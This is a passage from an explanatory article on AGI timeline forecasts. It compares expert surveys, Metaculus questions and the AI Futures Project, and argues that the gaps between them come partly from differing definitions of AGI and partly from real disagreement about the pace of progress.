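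The 2050 date in the last row assumes that AGI will exist before 2100, which the experts gave a median chance of 80%. If half of that falls before 2050, they give AGI only about a 40% chance by then. The date is also 24 years away, within the 15 to 25 years that forecasters have favoured since the 1950s. This is a reason not to treat it as a precise estimate, though it doesn't make it wrong. According to Mitchell, surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2018 gave medians between 2040 and 2060. The typical expert's date has therefore hardly moved in a decade of rapid change, though the surveys used different questions.

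### Do forecasters disagree about the pace or the definition?

Two people can agree about everything AI will be able to do in each of the next twenty years and still give different dates for AGI, because they define it differently. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI is already here. Someone who uses Hendrycks and colleagues' definition could accept all his facts and still disagree, because a model that can't store new memories doesn't meet that definition. More evidence about the speed of progress wouldn't resolve this disagreement.

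The two Metaculus questions show how large this effect can be. The dates are four years apart, and most of that gap probably comes from the definitions, since both questions drew similar numbers of forecasters on the same site.

Definitions explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who disagree about the pace of progress itself. Besides the superhuman researcher, the project forecasts when AI will be at least as good as the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. Apart from the word "almost", this is about as demanding as the institute's definition. According to Globaia, the project's forecasters give it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. The institute's experts don't reach a 50% chance until more than twenty years later. They answered in April and May, before METR's report.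 The report might have moved some of them, but one report about one company seems unlikely to close a gap of that size.

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes society, and that facts about the machines won't settle them. This is plausible for the question they focus on, whether AGI would transform human life. Someone who thinks factories took decades to make good use of electricity may expect that making good use of AGI will also take decades, however capable it is.

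This is less true of forecasts about what machines will be able to do. If no AI can do the work of a top AI researcher by the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the AI Futures Project will have been too optimistic about the pace. The 2050 forecast can't be tested in the same way so soon, although the experts who made it should change their minds if such a system appears.
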